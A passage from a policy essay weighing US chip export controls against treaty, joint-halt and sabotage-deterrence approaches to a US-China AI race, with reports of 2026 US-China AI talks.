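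Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo think that trying to get ahead creates the pressure Amodei wants to relieve. A government that loses access to foreign chips may conclude that its rival means to keep it weak, and then spend more on its own industry and treat the rival's safety proposals as part of the same plan. Triolo adds in The Cairo Review that the idea of controlling computing power began as a way to prevent misuse of AI in general, and that Washington narrowed it to China.

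The official Chinese reply to Amodei's September essay fits this account. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Beijing would probably have distrusted any American proposal to slow down, but Amodei's requests for tighter controls made this one easy to dismiss.

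The idea of a race may also make the United States less cautious. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used fear of China to promote policies ranging from export controls to lighter regulation. If that fear leads to both, the United States may gain a few months for safety work from the controls but find it harder to pass laws requiring that work.

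The controls gave Chinese companies strong reasons to replace foreign chips and machines, but there is much less evidence that they pushed China into a race for superintelligence. Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while its best developers were short of chips, which a government in such a race would be very unlikely to do. It seems to be preparing for a long industrial contest.

That could change if the American lead became much larger. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China's fairly calm response to a lead of several months is weak evidence of how it would respond to a lead it thought was permanent.

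### Chips as a basis for a treaty

A treaty to limit AI would need something inspectors can check. Chips are easier to check than new training methods because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and large groups of them use a lot of electricity. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory, inspect large data centres, and require permission for training runs above a certain size.

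A treaty might ban unapproved runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export list. A run of that size would take about 32,000 H100s three months. Today's estimates of the chips smuggled into China are far too rough to reveal a hidden cluster that small. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is enough chips for 40 such runs at once.

The existing controls both help and hinder verification of a treaty limit. Limits on chipmaking equipment keep the number of advanced factories small, which leaves fewer places to inspect. But bans on chips encourage smugglers to hide them, and they give China a reason to build a supply chain that no foreign register covers. For smuggled chips to count towards a treaty limit, China would have to declare them, and it would do so only if declaring them didn't lead to new penalties.

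Chatham House doubts that control over hardware can last, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a ninth as many in two years, which about 3,500 H100s could perform in three months. A treaty would therefore have to lower its limit regularly, and eventually the limit would cover ordinary business clusters. Chatham House would still use compute limits, but would combine them with checks on who uses advanced AI through the cloud and restrictions on what they can ask models to do, since evading all three is harder than evading one. The added measures wouldn't work for models that anyone can download, which include many of the best Chinese models.

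The controls might also help bring about a treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten severe trade limits to encourage an equal one. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose Beijing values a free race at 8, an equal treaty at 6, a race under severe trade limits at 4, and a treaty that keeps it behind at 2. It would reject the equal treaty if it could race freely, but accept it if the alternative were a race under trade limits. It would reject the unequal treaty in both cases.

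Export controls can push China toward a treaty only if Beijing believes that signing would bring relief from them. If Washington keeps the controls whatever China does, they give it no added reason to sign. Triolo thinks that isolating China until it accepts the terms offered misjudges how great powers behave. China can also respond to threats with its own restrictions on minerals.

Washington would also have to offer something that China wants. Beijing has asked for easier access to high-bandwidth memory and turned away most of the H200s, so memory and chipmaking machines would probably be worth more in a negotiation than finished AI chips. They are also riskier to offer. If the treaty collapsed after two years, Washington could stop selling chips, but China would go on using the machines it already had.

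### The case for a joint halt

Lifland accepts much of Amodei's account of the danger but thinks a national lead is the wrong remedy. In his view, nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

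He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing, and try to slow China down. So even a supporter of a joint halt might want export controls as a fallback. He rejects relying on them instead of an agreement.

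Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. They differ most on how long the safety work will take. If it takes 18 months, a long American lead might be enough. If it takes ten years, the controls would fall far short even under the most optimistic forecast, and an American victory in the race would not help. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

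A joint halt has its own serious weakness. It would need better verification than a limit on the largest training runs, because a company that secretly continued its research could gain a great deal while everyone else had stopped.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect each great power to see a rival's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to its own survival. Because training depends on large, visible data centres, the threatened country can interfere with it. That country might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear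 mutual assured destruction.

They still want export controls, but mainly to keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments guard uranium. They also want officials to track where each chip goes. Their argument implies that the United States would find it hard to keep a very large lead over China, because China would have more reason to attack as the United States got closer to a decisive advantage.

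Deterrence of this kind depends on each government knowing roughly how close the other is. A breakthrough in training methods is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because the data centre where it happens may look the same as before. Triolo therefore fears pre-emptive attacks, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of them will keep the race in check. Both could be right if the threat usually works but fails once with disastrous results.

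### How AI research by AI changes the answer

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that because AI can help build smarter AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Murrell (2025) noted in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* that this claim was tentative. The claim matters a great deal to the case for controls, because a lead of a few months is worth much more if it grows by itself.

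Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI reaches a level at which it makes research five times as fast. In the six months before the Chinese company reaches that level, the American company makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. The Chinese company is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability is five times as large. If the American company instead pauses for six months when it reaches that level, its rival catches up. The American company would therefore lose the most by pausing just when a pause would be most useful for safety.

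Whether the larger gap lasts depends on what limits research at that stage. If the limit is computing power for experiments, the country with more chips will keep moving faster, and chip controls could be decisive. But if a follower can steal the leading model or train on its answers, the gap will close again.

If such AI is likely within two years, Washington has reason to negotiate now as well as restrict chips, because a treaty with inspections would take time to set up. If it is 15 years away, there is more time to negotiate, but by then China may make enough of its own chips that access to American ones is worth little as a concession. In that case, Washington would do better to trade the controls away early.

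### Talks that went ahead despite new controls

Events in 2026 suggest that tighter controls don't make talks on AI impossible. The commerce ministry issued its hostile reply to Amodei's essay on 14 September. Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

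The agreement was modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Before the visit, the Center for American Progress had proposed five outcomes for the AI talks. The governments adopted one, an emergency channel, and something like another, regular meetings. They did not announce two others, a shared definition of a genuine security threat and a commitment to publish safety research.

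Export controls were only part of the reason for this. The Center for American Progress warned that Chinese complaints about them, and American complaints about distillation, could take up all the time. Washington was also reluctant to restrict its own companies. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

BIS issued the remote-access rule on November 16, as Trump was leaving for China, and Beijing condemned it hours before he arrived, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents still met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

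Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In November 2024, two years after the first chip controls, Xi and President Biden had promised that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would extend that promise.

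The Shenzhen meeting is good evidence against the claim that new controls end talks, but it has limits. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi, so Beijing may have learned to discount such moves. Both governments also wanted the meeting for trade reasons. Their promises on AI required almost no sacrifice, since neither agreed to train a smaller model or give up any chips. The meeting therefore doesn't show whether the controls would block an agreement that required real sacrifices.

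The Cold War provides one encouraging precedent for cooperation under export controls. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The Western technology embargo was fully in force at the time, and Congress was still angry about the Toshiba affair. But the embargo did not cover the missiles that the treaty abolished. An AI treaty would probably have to limit the same chips that Washington is trying to deny China, so the two governments would find it harder to negotiate it separately from the export controls.
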